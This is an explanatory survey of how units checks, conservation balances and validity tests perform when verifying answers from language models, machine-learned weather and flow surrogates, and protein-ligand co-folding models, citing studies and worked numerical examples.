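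Programmers often misidentify units in unfamiliar code. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (2018), Ore, Elbaum and colleagues recruited 71 programmers through an online labour market and showed each of them ten short pieces of robotics code. For each piece, the programmers chose the unit of one marked variable from 21 options. Without help, they chose correctly 51% of the time, and a correct choice took 136 seconds on average. At that pace, annotating 100,000 declarations would take nearly 3,800 hours. The code's developers would presumably do better, since three quarters of the participants had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems.

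Ore and colleagues also showed a suggested unit with some of the questions and warned that it might not be correct. Correct suggestions raised accuracy to 73%, and incorrect ones lowered it to 28%. This is a problem whenever a language model proposes units and a person approves them. If the suggestions were right 90% of the time and people responded as they did in the study, their accuracy would be about 68%, lower than the 90% they would get by accepting every suggestion. People might, however, trust a tool with a good record more than these participants trusted the suggestions.

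Showing several suggestions at once may be a simple remedy. In *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, a follow-up with 97 developers, accuracy without help was again 51%. Showing three suggestions at once kept the benefit of a correct suggestion without the harm of a wrong one.

### Units in a weather model

In *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024) tried inference on the Weather Research and Forecasting model, a mature, widely used program with more than half a million lines of Fortran. They chose three parts from files whose comments described many of the units, and looked up the missing units in textbooks and papers.

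| Part of the model | Lines of code | Declarations added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (aerorate_so2) | 82 | 18 | The code multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶ to convert grams to micrograms |
| Ocean mixed layer | 127 | 25 | Intermediate values for wind speed had contradictory units |
| Water vapour saturation | 693 | 28 | False alarm about kelvins and degrees Celsius |

The mistake in the chemistry code makes a value too small by a factor of 10¹². The false alarm came from an equation that combined a temperature change in kelvins with one in degrees Celsius. A change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius, so the equation was correct. Mixing the units would be a serious error for temperatures themselves, because the two scales differ by 273.15.

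Finding two inconsistencies in about 900 lines is a good result for 71 declarations. But Danish and colleagues did not choose the files at random, so we can't estimate how many such errors the other half a million lines contain.

### Units in model answers

Written answers are easier to check than code, because language models usually put units next to their numbers. *BioDimBench* tests whether graders use these units. It contains 500 biomedical word problems, generated from templates, on topics such as doses and dilutions. Some of its 3,000 candidate solutions contain deliberate errors in arithmetic, formula, conversion or unit.

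A grader that compared only the number with the reference answer rejected 60% of the wrong solutions, while one that also compared the unit rejected all of them. The published scores imply that neither grader rejected any correct solutions.

The perfect score isn't surprising, since the errors were of exactly the kinds this grader tests for. Both graders also had the right answer to compare with. Without a reference answer, a units check would have missed every arithmetic slip that left the unit intact. The result is better evidence that benchmarks shouldn't grade only the number than that units checks work as oversight.

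### A verifier combined with a learned scorer

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a units check with a learned judge. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In this system, a conventional program (the verifier) tests whether each calculation is valid, and a neural network (the scorer) judges whether it is the right calculation for the problem.

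The model that solves the problem must write each step in a fixed format. Each step names an operation, such as calculating kinetic energy, points to the earlier quantities it uses, and gives a result with a value and a unit. The library of operations contains 128 mathematical and physical calculations and 15 logical operations.

Before the solution starts, a small language model extracts the given quantities and their units from the question. It extracted all of them correctly in 95.2% of validation cases. In the remaining cases, the verifier starts with wrong or missing data.

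The verifier applies three tests to each step:

- The step must have the right format and types of input.
- The stated value v must agree with the value v* that the verifier gets by repeating the operation. The condition is |v* − v| / max(|v*|, ε) < ε, with ε = 10⁻⁵.
- The stated unit must match the unit of the recalculated result. A software library called Pint handles equivalent forms, such as the joule and kg·m²/s².

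The tolerance is strict enough to cause false alarms. A model that rounds √9.8 to 3.13 fails because it is off by about 1.6 parts in 10,000.

Zi and colleagues trained the scorer on errors that the verifier can't detect. They had GPT-5.2 alter correct steps by proposing either a different formula or a different variable with the same unit. A program then recalculated the result so that the altered step passed all three tests. The training penalised the scorer unless it rated the correct step at least 0.5 higher than the altered one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main training set had 140,000 correct steps and as many altered ones, all based on mathematics problems. For science questions, they added 1,000 of each from physics and chemistry.

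In their example, a 2 kg object moves at 3 m/s and the question asks for its kinetic energy, which is 9 joules. The altered step calculates its momentum instead, 6 kg·m/s. The multiplication and the unit are both correct for momentum, so the step passes the verifier, and rejecting it is left to the scorer. A simple addition to the verifier would catch this error by comparing the unit of the final answer with the kind of quantity in the question, since kg·m/s is not a unit of energy.

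When the system solves a problem, it keeps eight partial solutions and generates four possible next steps for each. It discards the steps that fail the verifier and uses the scorer to rank the rest. Adding the verifier improved the results on every benchmark:

| Test | Scorer alone | Verifier and scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in mathematics solutions (ProcessBench, average F1) | 68.8 | 74.2 |
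| Soundness of judgments about steps (PRMBench) | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, guided by the system | 47.8% | 51.5% |

F1 on ProcessBench combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. On the benchmark's hardest set of problems, the full system found the error in 56.8% of faulty solutions and accepted 82.5% of correct ones. The system's average F1 was 74.2, only slightly better than the 73.5 of the best existing scorer in the comparison.

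Zi and colleagues also added the components one at a time. The fixed format had almost no effect on its own. The verifier then added 4.3 points on one set of mathematics problems, an ordinary scorer added a further 3.4, and training the scorer on the altered steps added another 3.8. A scorer trained on both kinds of altered step reached an F1 of 75.4, compared with 71.2 for one trained only on wrong formulas and 70.9 for one trained only on wrong variables.

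None of these experiments separates the units test from the other two. Most of the benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, where few quantities have units, so the gains there must come mainly from repeating the arithmetic. On science questions the verifier added 3.6 points on average, which could also come mostly from repeating the arithmetic. That gain is too little evidence for Zi and colleagues' conclusion that failures in physics stem mostly from structural and dimensional errors, such as incorrect unit conversions. The model that solved the mathematics problems had only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind.

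The verifier also can't check every step. It abstained on 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus but on 38.5% in geometry, where the scorer had to judge the calculation as well as its relevance.

### Errors that leave the units unchanged

As the pendulum formula showed, a units check can't detect a wrong numerical factor. Danish and colleagues cite a theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy that makes this limitation precise. Suppose a function takes one quantity and returns a result in the same unit, whatever that unit is. The function must then multiply its input by some constant k, and the units don't determine the value of k.

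Units determine much less when a problem has several quantities with the same units. Suppose a ball of radius r floats in water and its lowest point is at depth h. The ratio h/r is a pure number, so we can multiply a formula by any function of h/r without changing its units. The volume under water is πh²(r − h/3), but πh²r and πr²h would also pass a units check. Either would give the wrong buoyant force in F = ρgV.

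The same ambiguity arises in programs that search for formulas to fit data. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) uses units to discard candidate formulas, but still needs the data to choose among the rest.

A model can also put the wrong variable into the right formula. If a 1,000 kg car brakes from 30 m/s to 10 m/s, its final kinetic energy is 50,000 joules. A model that uses the initial speed gets 450,000 joules, which is nine times too large but has the right units, so a units check misses the error. This is why Zi and colleagues trained their scorer on swapped variables.

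Different physical quantities can share a unit too. Torque (the turning effect of a force) and work (the energy a force transfers) are both a force times a distance, so they have the same exponents, (1, 2, −2). A program can add them without failing a units check, although the sum is meaningless.

McKeever's remedy is to give each quantity a name as well as a unit. The program then rejects any sum of a quantity named "torque" and one named "work". But multiplication produces a new kind of quantity, and the units don't determine whether force times distance is a torque or an amount of work, so the result has no name. McKeever therefore asks programmers to put such multiplications inside functions that declare the name of their result. This catches more errors but requires more declarations, and it doesn't help with the braking car, where both variables are speeds.

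Angles are hard to check because a radian is a length divided by a length, which makes it a pure number. A dimension check can't distinguish 30 degrees from 30 radians, although the sine of the first is 0.5 and the sine of the second is about −0.99. It also accepts revolutions per second in place of radians per second, an error of a factor of 2π. Software can treat the radian as a separate base unit, but then it rejects correct formulas. For example, multiplying an arc's radius by its angle would give its length in metre-radians instead of metres.

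An angle can have the right unit but be measured from the wrong starting point. Taylor and colleagues found that ArduPilot accepted messages about the direction of an obstacle without checking whether the angle was relative to the drone or something else, such as the front of the sensor. A drone could fail to detect that it was on course for a collision. Their program caught the bug because it records a frame of reference along with each unit. ArduPilot's developers agreed on a fix that discards messages in any frame other than the drone's.

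### False alarms

Many useful formulas do not balance because they summarise data instead of following from physical laws. Doctors can estimate how fast a man's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, with the formula

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine level)

where the age is in years, the weight in kilograms and the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre of blood. The result is in millilitres per minute, a volume divided by a time. If we treat 72 as a pure number, the units of the formula give a volume multiplied by a time, so a units check rejects it. The formula is a fit to measurements, and the missing units are hidden in the constant.

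A programmer can avoid the false alarm by declaring the units of the inputs and the result and exempting the formula itself from the check. This still catches some important errors. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), on medical calculations by language models, gives the example of a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre entered without conversion into a formula that requires milligrams per decilitre, where the correct input is about 1.5.

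The units that theoretical physicists use cause false alarms for a different reason. Particle physicists often choose units in which the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal 1, and then leave both constants out of their equations. The relation E² = p²c² + m²c⁴ between energy, momentum and mass becomes E² = p² + m², which an ordinary dimension check rejects because momentum and mass have different dimensions.

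The check can use the same convention, but it then becomes much weaker. When c and ħ are pure numbers, energy, momentum and mass all have the same dimension, and length has the dimension of one divided by energy. The three exponents of mechanics reduce to one. Speeds are also pure numbers, so ½mv² and ½mv³ both pass as energies, although an ordinary check would reject ½mv³.

### How many model errors involve units?

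In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the errors that language models made on graduate-level problems about solids and liquids. Fewer than 2% were errors in units or dimensions. The largest class was the misuse of concepts and physical models, which accounted for 66.5% of the errors GPT-4o itself made on the problems. Both figures depend on GPT-4o's classifications, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

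Several newer studies do not count unit errors separately. *PhysElite* (2026), for example, groups unit conversion mistakes with arithmetic and substitution mistakes. In the *Physics-R1* sample of 100 faulty olympiad answers, 5 had the correct expression but a value wrong by a factor of ten or more. Confusing milligrams with micrograms would probably produce this kind of error, but so would many other mistakes.

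A units check often misses the errors that strong models still make. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that stronger models usually apply the physics correctly on quantum field theory problems. When they fail, it is because they miscalculate, substitute a familiar textbook result for the one the question needs, or answer for a different quantity. A substituted textbook result normally has the right units if it is for the same quantity.

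*PHYRD* (2026), which tests models on problems from theoretical physics research, compared 209 pairs of answers, with and without tools. Tools reduced calculation errors from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. A units check may also miss many of the remaining calculation errors, since this category includes wrong signs and coefficients.

If a units check detected only 2% of wrong answers and raised no false alarms, a pass would increase our confidence in an answer from 70% to 70.4%. The real detection rate is probably higher, because other kinds of mistakes can also make the units wrong. For example, a units check catches the algebra mistake of giving the ball's speed on the ramp as 2gh. To measure the rate, someone would have to run the check on a large sample of wrong answers from current models.

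The rate will also depend on the task. Taylor and colleagues cite research that attributes more than 10% of the bugs in drone software to unit errors, and over 30% of those errors cause crashes. A units check is therefore likely to be more useful for code whose parts exchange numbers without units than for a textbook derivation.

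## What do conservation and validity checks reveal about computed results?

Conservation and validity checks test computed results, unlike a units check, which can run on a formula before anything is computed. The results may come from a simulation or from a surrogate, a machine-learning model trained to imitate a slower simulation. The checks find mass or energy that appears from nowhere and molecules with impossible shapes. They are much worse at separating accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. In recent audits of weather models and predicted molecular structures, whether a prediction failed a check had little to do with how accurate it was.

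### Turning a balance into a test

Suppose a simulation tracks the water in a tank. Let M₀ be the mass of water at the start and M₁ the mass after a time τ. Let B be the average net rate at which water flows out, and S the average rate at which anything inside the tank produces water. The balance is

M₁ − M₀ = τS − τB

and the residual is the difference between the two sides. Shikhman (2026), in *PDECheck*, divides the residual by the total size of the terms, which gives a number between 0 and 1:

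E = |M₁ − M₀ + τB − τS| / (|M₀| + |M₁| + τ|B| + τ|S|)

If the tank starts with 100 kg, gains 2 kg per second through one pipe and loses 1.5 kg per second through another, it should hold 105 kg after ten seconds. A simulation that reports 104 kg has a residual of 1 kg, and E is 1/209, or about 0.5%. It passes with a tolerance of 1% and fails with a tolerance of 0.1%. The choice of denominator also matters, because the missing kilogram is about 0.5% of all the terms together but 20% of the 5 kg change that the simulation was supposed to calculate.

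Because the tank is open, a test for constant mass would reject the correct answer of 105 kg and accept the incorrect answer of 100 kg.

Friction causes the same problem for energy. An 80 kg skydiver falling at a steady 50 m/s loses about 39,000 joules of mechanical energy to the air every second, so a test for constant energy would reject a correct simulation. A test that energy never increases would accept it, but would also accept a simulation with half or twice the right drag. The full energy balance is stricter because it requires the loss to equal the work done against drag. Drag grows with the square of the speed, so the force is kv², where k depends on the skydiver and the air. The work per second is the force times the speed, or kv³, so a simulation with the wrong k fails.

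### An oscillator that keeps its energy and is still wrong

The energy of a mass on a frictionless spring does stay constant. If x is its position, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, the energy per kilogram is ½v² + ½ω²x². The simplest way to simulate the motion, the explicit Euler method, uses the current velocity and acceleration to advance by a short time h:

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

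If we put the new values into the formula for the energy, the terms in xv cancel and we get

½v′² + ½ω²x′² = (1 + ω²h²)(½v² + ½ω²x²)

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h². With ωh = 0.1, the factor is 1.01 and the energy grows 2.7-fold after 100 steps, so the simulation would fail the check at any sensible tolerance. With steps a tenth as long, covering the same time takes 1,000 steps and the energy grows by 10.5%. With steps a hundredth as long, it grows by 1%, and whether the simulation passes depends on the tolerance.

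The implicit midpoint rule uses the average of the old and new values instead:

x′ = x + h(v + v′)/2

v′ = v − hω²(x + x′)/2

In each step, ω²x² changes by hω²(x + x′)(v + v′)/2 and v² changes by the opposite amount, so the energy stays exactly constant for any step size.

The simulated oscillation runs slow, however. The true motion advances by ωh radians per step, while the midpoint rule advances by 2 arctan(ωh/2). With ωh = 1, that is 0.927 radians instead of 1. After 43 steps the simulation is 3.13 radians behind, or about half a cycle, even though the energy check has passed at every step. If the mass started at rest 1 cm to the right of the centre, it should now be 0.56 cm to the right, but the simulation puts it 0.57 cm to the left.

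Rerunning the simulation with half the step size would expose the error. Over the same time, the new run advances 42.1 radians and the old one 39.9, so at least one is wrong. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answer either.

### Tests on learned simulators

Shikhman's program, also called PDECheck, applies tests like these to surrogates for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature vary in space and time. It checks whether mass balances, densities and pressures stay positive, energy follows its law, and one long step gives the same result as two short ones. Where a reference solution exists, it also measures the prediction error.

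Shikhman planted four defects in an exact solver to find out what each test catches. The solver computes how a substance spreads out as it drifts around a closed loop.

| Simulator | Prediction error | Mass balance residual | Difference between one long step and two short ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the starting state unchanged | 7.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Clock runs increasingly fast | 0.9% | 0 | 0.4% |
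| Four times the right diffusion | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Adds substance everywhere | 7.9% | 3.8% | 0 |

The mass balance detected only the added substance, and the step test only the faulty clock. A simulator that does nothing passes both checks, keeps every density positive and never gains energy.

Better-chosen balances would catch the two defects that went undetected. The frozen simulator generally fails a balance taken over only part of the loop, because substance flows across the ends of that segment while the amount inside doesn't change. The simulator with too much diffusion passes a test that energy never rises, but it loses energy about four times as fast as it would with the true diffusion.

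Shikhman also trained neural networks on three equations: heat flow, transport at a constant speed, and Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid. Some of the networks had a training penalty on the difference between the results of one long step and two short ones. On the transport problem, networks with and without the penalty were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.26% and 0.23%, but the difference between one step and two was 1.48 times as large without the penalty, which would not have been visible from the prediction error.

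But the networks with the smaller difference did not forecast more accurately. When Shikhman ran both kinds four times further into the future, the error was 1.03% with the penalty and 0.89% without it. Across all the networks, the step test had almost no correlation with the error of these long forecasts for heat flow (0.09) or Burgers' equation (0.06), but the correlation was 0.46 for transport.

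The step test also needs access to the model. Shikhman altered the clock of a heat-flow network in two ways that led to exactly the same final state, with an error of 1.0%. Taking two steps instead of one changed the result by 0.05% in one version and 0.51% in the other. Someone who had only the saved final states could not have told the two versions apart.

False passes were even clearer on larger problems. Shikhman blurred a network's predictions for a magnetised gas by averaging each point with its neighbours. This raised the prediction error from 28% to 43%, but the mass balance residual stayed at 0.0016, because blurring moves mass around without creating or destroying any. Magnetic fields must also have zero divergence, which means that no field lines begin or end anywhere, and blurring improved the result of this test, reducing the violation from 0.26 to 0.08.

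### Setting the tolerance

Even a correct simulation rarely has a residual of exactly zero, because computers divide space and time into finite pieces. Testers therefore usually run the check first on trusted results that used the same grid and numerical method, and set the tolerance just above the residuals they find. They can then deliberately introduce errors large enough to matter and see whether the resulting residuals exceed the tolerance.

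Sometimes no tolerance can separate accurate results from inaccurate ones. For the whole volume of magnetised gas, the reference simulation's mass balance residual was 0.0004 and the networks' were 0.0016 to 0.0038, so a tolerance of 0.001 would separate them. For one eighth of the volume, the program had to estimate the flow across the boundary from a coarse grid. The reference residual was then 0.0041 and the networks' were 0.0039 to 0.0066, so any tolerance that accepted the reference would also accept at least one network whose predictions were off by about a quarter. A balance over part of a system can catch errors that cancel over the whole, but it is also noisier.

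Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow*, show how noise can make a surrogate appear to obey a conservation law. They trained networks on simulated blood flow in the aortas of 37 patients and tested them on five more. Blood is practically incompressible, so as much must flow into any small volume as out of it, which means the velocity field should have zero divergence.

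A network that received the true speed and direction of the flow had an average divergence of 0.0027, in scaled units. The reference simulations had 0.0021, so the network seemed to conserve mass about as well as they did. But the mass check hardly distinguished this network from one that received only the shape of the aorta, which had a divergence of 0.0035. The second network's flow directions were wrong by 46° on average, compared with 4° for the first.

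Cieślak and Czyżewski then trained the same kind of network on pulsating flow in straight tubes, where a formula gives the exact answer. The true divergence was about 0.0001, and the networks' was about 0.1. They concluded that the low divergence in the aortas reflected a pattern in the training data rather than a law the networks had learned. This is plausible, but the straight-tube networks had only 24 training examples and overestimated the speed three- to fivefold, so a poor fit may explain part of the failure. In either case, passing the check on the aortas did not guarantee passing it on other flows.

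They also measured the noise in the check itself, which estimates divergence from the velocities at 16 neighbouring points. An artificial flow with exactly zero divergence gave a reading of about 0.01, which rose to 0.03 when they added 2% random noise to the velocities and to 0.12 with 10% noise. The aorta readings were all below 0.01, so they may show only that any violation was too small to measure. The straight-tube reading of 0.1 is about what random velocity errors of 10% would produce.

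The floor also depends on the flow, since the exact straight-tube solution gave a reading a hundred times lower than the artificial flow did. A tolerance of 0.001 would suit straight tubes but reject the reference simulations of the aortas, while a tolerance of 0.15 would accept nearly everything.

Reference data from simulations of very thin gases vary from run to run because the simulations follow a sample of molecules that collide at random. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, criticises error measures that ignore this noise and points out that a surrogate inherits the errors of the simulation it imitates. If that simulation conserves mass but models the collisions badly, the surrogate can pass a mass check and still reproduce the collision errors.

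### Weather models

Machine-learned weather models are a good test case because forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 does not strictly conserve mass and energy, as *WIND* (2026) notes, because each correction towards the observations can add or remove mass or energy.

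Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, audited ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. The mass of dry air should stay constant over ten days, so they measured its drift directly. Water vapour and energy enter and leave the atmosphere, and the archive lacked the data on these flows needed for a full balance, so for these two quantities they measured how far each forecast's trend departed from ERA5's.

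| Model | Method | Dry air (% per day) | Water vapour, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | Energy, relative to ERA5 (% per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | Physics simulation | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 |
| NeuralGCM | Physics solver with neural networks | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 |
| GraphCast | Neural network | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 |
| Pangu-Weather | Neural network | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 |

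The two pure neural networks drifted most in dry air and water vapour, but GraphCast's energy drifted less than that of HRES, a leading physics-based forecasting system. NeuralGCM's low figure for dry air is weak evidence because the archive did not include its surface pressure. Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's instead, which determines nearly all of the result. Only the dry-air check can run on a live forecast, because the others compare the forecast with ERA5, which does not yet cover the days ahead.

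These drifts were nearly useless for finding bad forecasts. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared them with the size of Pangu-Weather's errors in two standard variables, for temperature and pressure patterns. No drift explained more than 7.4% of the variation in error between forecasts.

GraphCast's forecasts lose about 160 billion tonnes of dry air per day, or 0.0031% of the atmosphere's total. By a rough calculation, ten days of this loss lowers the average surface pressure by only about 0.3 hectopascals, while pressure forecasts that far ahead are typically off by several hectopascals. Most of that error comes from misplaced weather systems, which don't change the global totals.

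A large violation is more informative. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports a 24-hour run of STRATA, a machine-learned model that simulates individual storms. Dry air increased by 0.51%, water vapour by 4.8% and total energy by 0.76%. In SCREAM, a physics-based model, the changes over the same day were 0.00%, 0.30% and −0.01%. An extra 0.51% of air raises the average surface pressure by about 5 hectopascals, so this violation alone proves a substantial error. The changes in water and energy are harder to interpret, because the run did not record how much entered or left through the surface and the top of the atmosphere.

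Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained a version of FuXi, a neural network weather model, to predict rain, evaporation, radiation and heat exchange. This let them calculate full balances for water and energy. The model's residuals in these balances stayed about as large as ERA5's for 15 days, so it would have passed a check with the tolerance set at the noise in ERA5.

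The first version still systematically predicted drizzle in places that are normally dry, such as the South Pole. A second version, with the conservation laws built in, largely avoided this and forecast most other variables better from about the fourth day. A model can therefore make an error that matters even when its imbalance is within the noise of the reference data. Sha and colleagues also caution that a forecast can violate a conservation law and still be accurate.

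Residuals can also be too small. In a column of air at rest, the pressure at each level supports the weight of the air above, and the real atmosphere stays close to this balance. By the tenth day, every model in Kasteleyn and colleagues' audit produced forecasts closer to the ideal balance than ERA5. GraphCast and HRES both had smaller residuals than ERA5, but the difference was more than ten times as large for GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the machine-learned models' low residuals to blurring, which removes the small-scale variation of real weather. A check that accepted any small residual would therefore favour blurred forecasts.

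### Molecular structures

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape together with the ligand's pose, meaning its position and shape. PoseBusters, a program that Buttenschoen and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a pose is physically possible. According to *PoseX* (2025), the program checks that the ligand is the right molecule with valid chemistry, that its internal geometry is plausible, and that it fits with its surroundings.

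*Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) lists 22 tests, and the tolerances are generous. Bond lengths may fall up to 25% outside their expected range, and the ligand's internal energy may be up to 100 times that of computer-generated shapes of the same molecule. Six of the tests could not fail here because they check for collisions with water and helper molecules that the input files did not contain. Two more check only whether the files load.

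Two papers that report a PoseBusters pass may have tested quite different things. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), on AI agents for drug discovery, applied 12 PoseBusters tests to the ligand alone, so a ligand could pass them all and still overlap the protein.

Accurate predictions by strong models now nearly always pass the PoseBusters validity checks. *Pearl* (2025) describes a co-folding model that, given five attempts per case, placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in 85.9% of cases on the Runs N' Poses benchmark. Requiring the pose to pass PoseBusters as well reduced this to 85.2%. These figures don't show how many of the model's inaccurate poses fail the checks.

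*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from more than 13,000 sets of 25 predictions by seven co-folding models. None of the 25 poses passed PoseBusters in 6.2% of all sets, and in 5.5% of the sets where all 25 poses were close to the truth. Because these rates are so similar, a user could infer very little about accuracy from a set's complete failure.

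Some of these failures identify real problems, since a pose can be in the right place and still have distorted bonds that a chemist would need to fix. Others are false alarms. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) found accurate poses that PoseBusters rejected because the ligand was bound to an ion, which brings atoms closer together than the program allows.

After removing the invalid poses, Broster and colleagues found that the most useful sign of accuracy was how closely a model's 25 predictions agreed with one another. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, their measure of agreement ranked the correct one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for a standard confidence score from the models. Agreement is not an invariant, though, because a model can produce the same wrong pose 25 times.

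*Pyrite* (2026), a benchmark for ranking poses, includes a finer physical test than a list of pass-or-fail rules. The test scores each pose with a standard estimate of how strongly the ligand and protein bind. For three public co-folding models, *Pyrite* reports that this energy score was barely better than chance at picking out the right pose. Among poses that already scored well, a better score could go with a less accurate pose.

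Software can also repair a pose before the check. The PoseBusters benchmark has 428 protein-ligand pairs with poses from seven models. *Molecular Embedding-Based Algorithm Selection in Protein-Ligand Docking* (2025) describes a second set of poses, in which a program adjusted each ligand to lower its energy while the protein stayed fixed. This adjustment can correct a stretched bond or a slight overlap, but a ligand in the wrong part of the protein will usually stay there.

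Like the blood-flow networks, co-folding models may pass validity checks because of what was in their training data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) cites evidence that they largely memorise ligand poses. A pose copied from an experimental structure has realistic bond lengths and angles, even if the ligand binds differently in the new protein. The same study found that Boltz-2, a widely used co-folding model, predicted accurate structures but got the proportions of a molecule's different shapes wrong in nearly every case. PoseBusters can't detect this error because it examines one structure at a time.

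## What does a pass mean when the law is built into the model?

If a model cannot break a law, passing a check for that law is no evidence that its output is right. This is common, because developers often build conservation laws into surrogates to make them more accurate and stable. An overseer then has to test something the design did not guarantee.

### Two ways to impose a law

One way is to penalise violations during training. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, describe the usual training loss, the quantity that training minimises. In slightly simplified notation, it is

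Loss = D + λ(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_N²)/N

D measures how badly the prediction fits the data, including the initial and boundary conditions. Each r is the residual of the governing equation at one of N points in space and time, and λ sets how heavily violations count. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) solves an equation by minimising such a loss, often with no data except the initial and boundary conditions.

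A penalty is a soft constraint, because the trained model can still violate the law. Roohi points out that a penalty lowers the average violation on the training data but doesn't guarantee that the model obeys the law at any single point or under unfamiliar conditions.

A hard constraint makes it impossible for a model's output to violate the law. Developers can design the network so that every output obeys the law, or add a final step, called a projection, that corrects each output. Suppose a network divides a closed tank into 50 cells and predicts 104 kg of water in total, when the tank holds 100 kg. The projection could subtract 0.08 kg from every cell to bring the total to 100 kg.

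Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) explain in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* that a hard constraint removes functions that break the law from the set a model can represent, whereas a penalty leaves them in the set but steers training towards others.

### What happens to the check

When a hard constraint guarantees an invariant, every answer passes the check, so the check's detection rate is zero. In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 answers were correct, and a check that caught 120 of the wrong ones raised confidence in a passing answer to about 80%. If a projection makes every answer satisfy the invariant but leaves the wrong answers wrong, all 1,000 pass, including the 120 that the check used to catch, and confidence stays at 70%.

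The projection may also make some answers correct. If it raises the number of correct answers to 800, confidence is 80% again, and the user has 100 more correct answers than before. That would be worthwhile, but the user cannot tell from the check whether it happened, because every answer passes whether or not the projection corrected any.

The check is still worth running once because it can reveal a bug in the code that enforces the constraint, but it won't show that the developer imposed the wrong law. For the open tank in the previous section, a projection that kept the mass constant would change the correct 105 kg to 100 kg, and the result would pass a test for constant mass.

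A pass means a little more when training only penalizes violations of the law, because the model could still have failed. But the penalty has already pushed the model towards passing, so a small residual at the training points mostly shows that the training worked. The same concern applies to a language model whose reward includes a physics check.

### A mixture that changes its composition

The two methods differ most clearly in long simulations. In *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics*, Yadav, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a network to simulate an alloy of two substances, A and B, that separate into distinct regions. The network works with a field ψ, the local density of A minus that of B. Atoms move but do not change type, so the average of ψ must stay constant.

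The network f predicts the field a short time ahead, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. After every step, a projection corrects the average:

ψ_new = f(ψ) − ⟨f(ψ)⟩ + ⟨ψ⟩

where ⟨ ⟩ means the average over all positions. The new average equals the old one whatever the network predicts, so even an untrained network would conserve the composition perfectly.

Yadav and colleagues also trained a version without the projection that only penalized changes in the average. Over about 2,000 steps, a 50:50 mixture drifted to 47.5:52.5 and a 35:65 mixture to 37.5:62.5. The R² score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, fell to nearly zero. With the projection, it stayed above 0.8.

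The penalty probably failed because the drift in each step was too small to matter in training. The average of ψ drifted by about 0.000025 per step, which accumulated to an obvious error of about 0.05. The penalty is the square of the change in one step, roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so removing the drift would hardly have lowered the loss.

But the drift is too small to directly explain the loss of accuracy. In most places ψ is close to −1 or 1, so adding 0.05 everywhere would lower R² by less than 0.01. The regions of A and B must have had the wrong shapes or positions. The changing composition may have caused this, or the retrained network may have been worse for other reasons. Yadav and colleagues removed the projection from both training and simulation, so their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

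The projection adds the same number at every position, so it can't correct a misplaced region either. Any pattern with the right average passes a composition check.

### GENERIC-FNO: an exact guarantee about the wrong energy

Sulskis and Ravi (2026), in *GENERIC-FNO*, built a surrogate that obeys two laws at once, by design: energy stays constant and entropy never falls. They started from a Fourier neural operator (FNO), a standard type of network for imitating simulations, and gave it the structure of a theory of thermodynamics called GENERIC. In this theory, a field u changes according to

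∂u/∂t = L(δE/δu) + M(δS/δu)

Here E is the energy and S the entropy. The term δE/δu describes how the energy responds to a small change in the field at each point, and δS/δu does the same for entropy. L produces reversible motion, such as a wave that travels without fading, and M produces irreversible change, such as the spread of heat.

The energy stays constant for two reasons. L has a form of antisymmetry that makes its contribution to the energy cancel out. M could still change the energy, so the model removes any component in the direction of δE/δu from M's input and output. A matching projection stops L from changing the entropy. Sulskis and Ravi confirmed that these properties hold to about 13 decimal places, even in an untrained network with random weights.

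But E and S are themselves neural networks, and training adjusts them only to make the predicted fields match the data. The guarantee therefore applies to whatever quantity E turns out to be, which may not be the physical energy.

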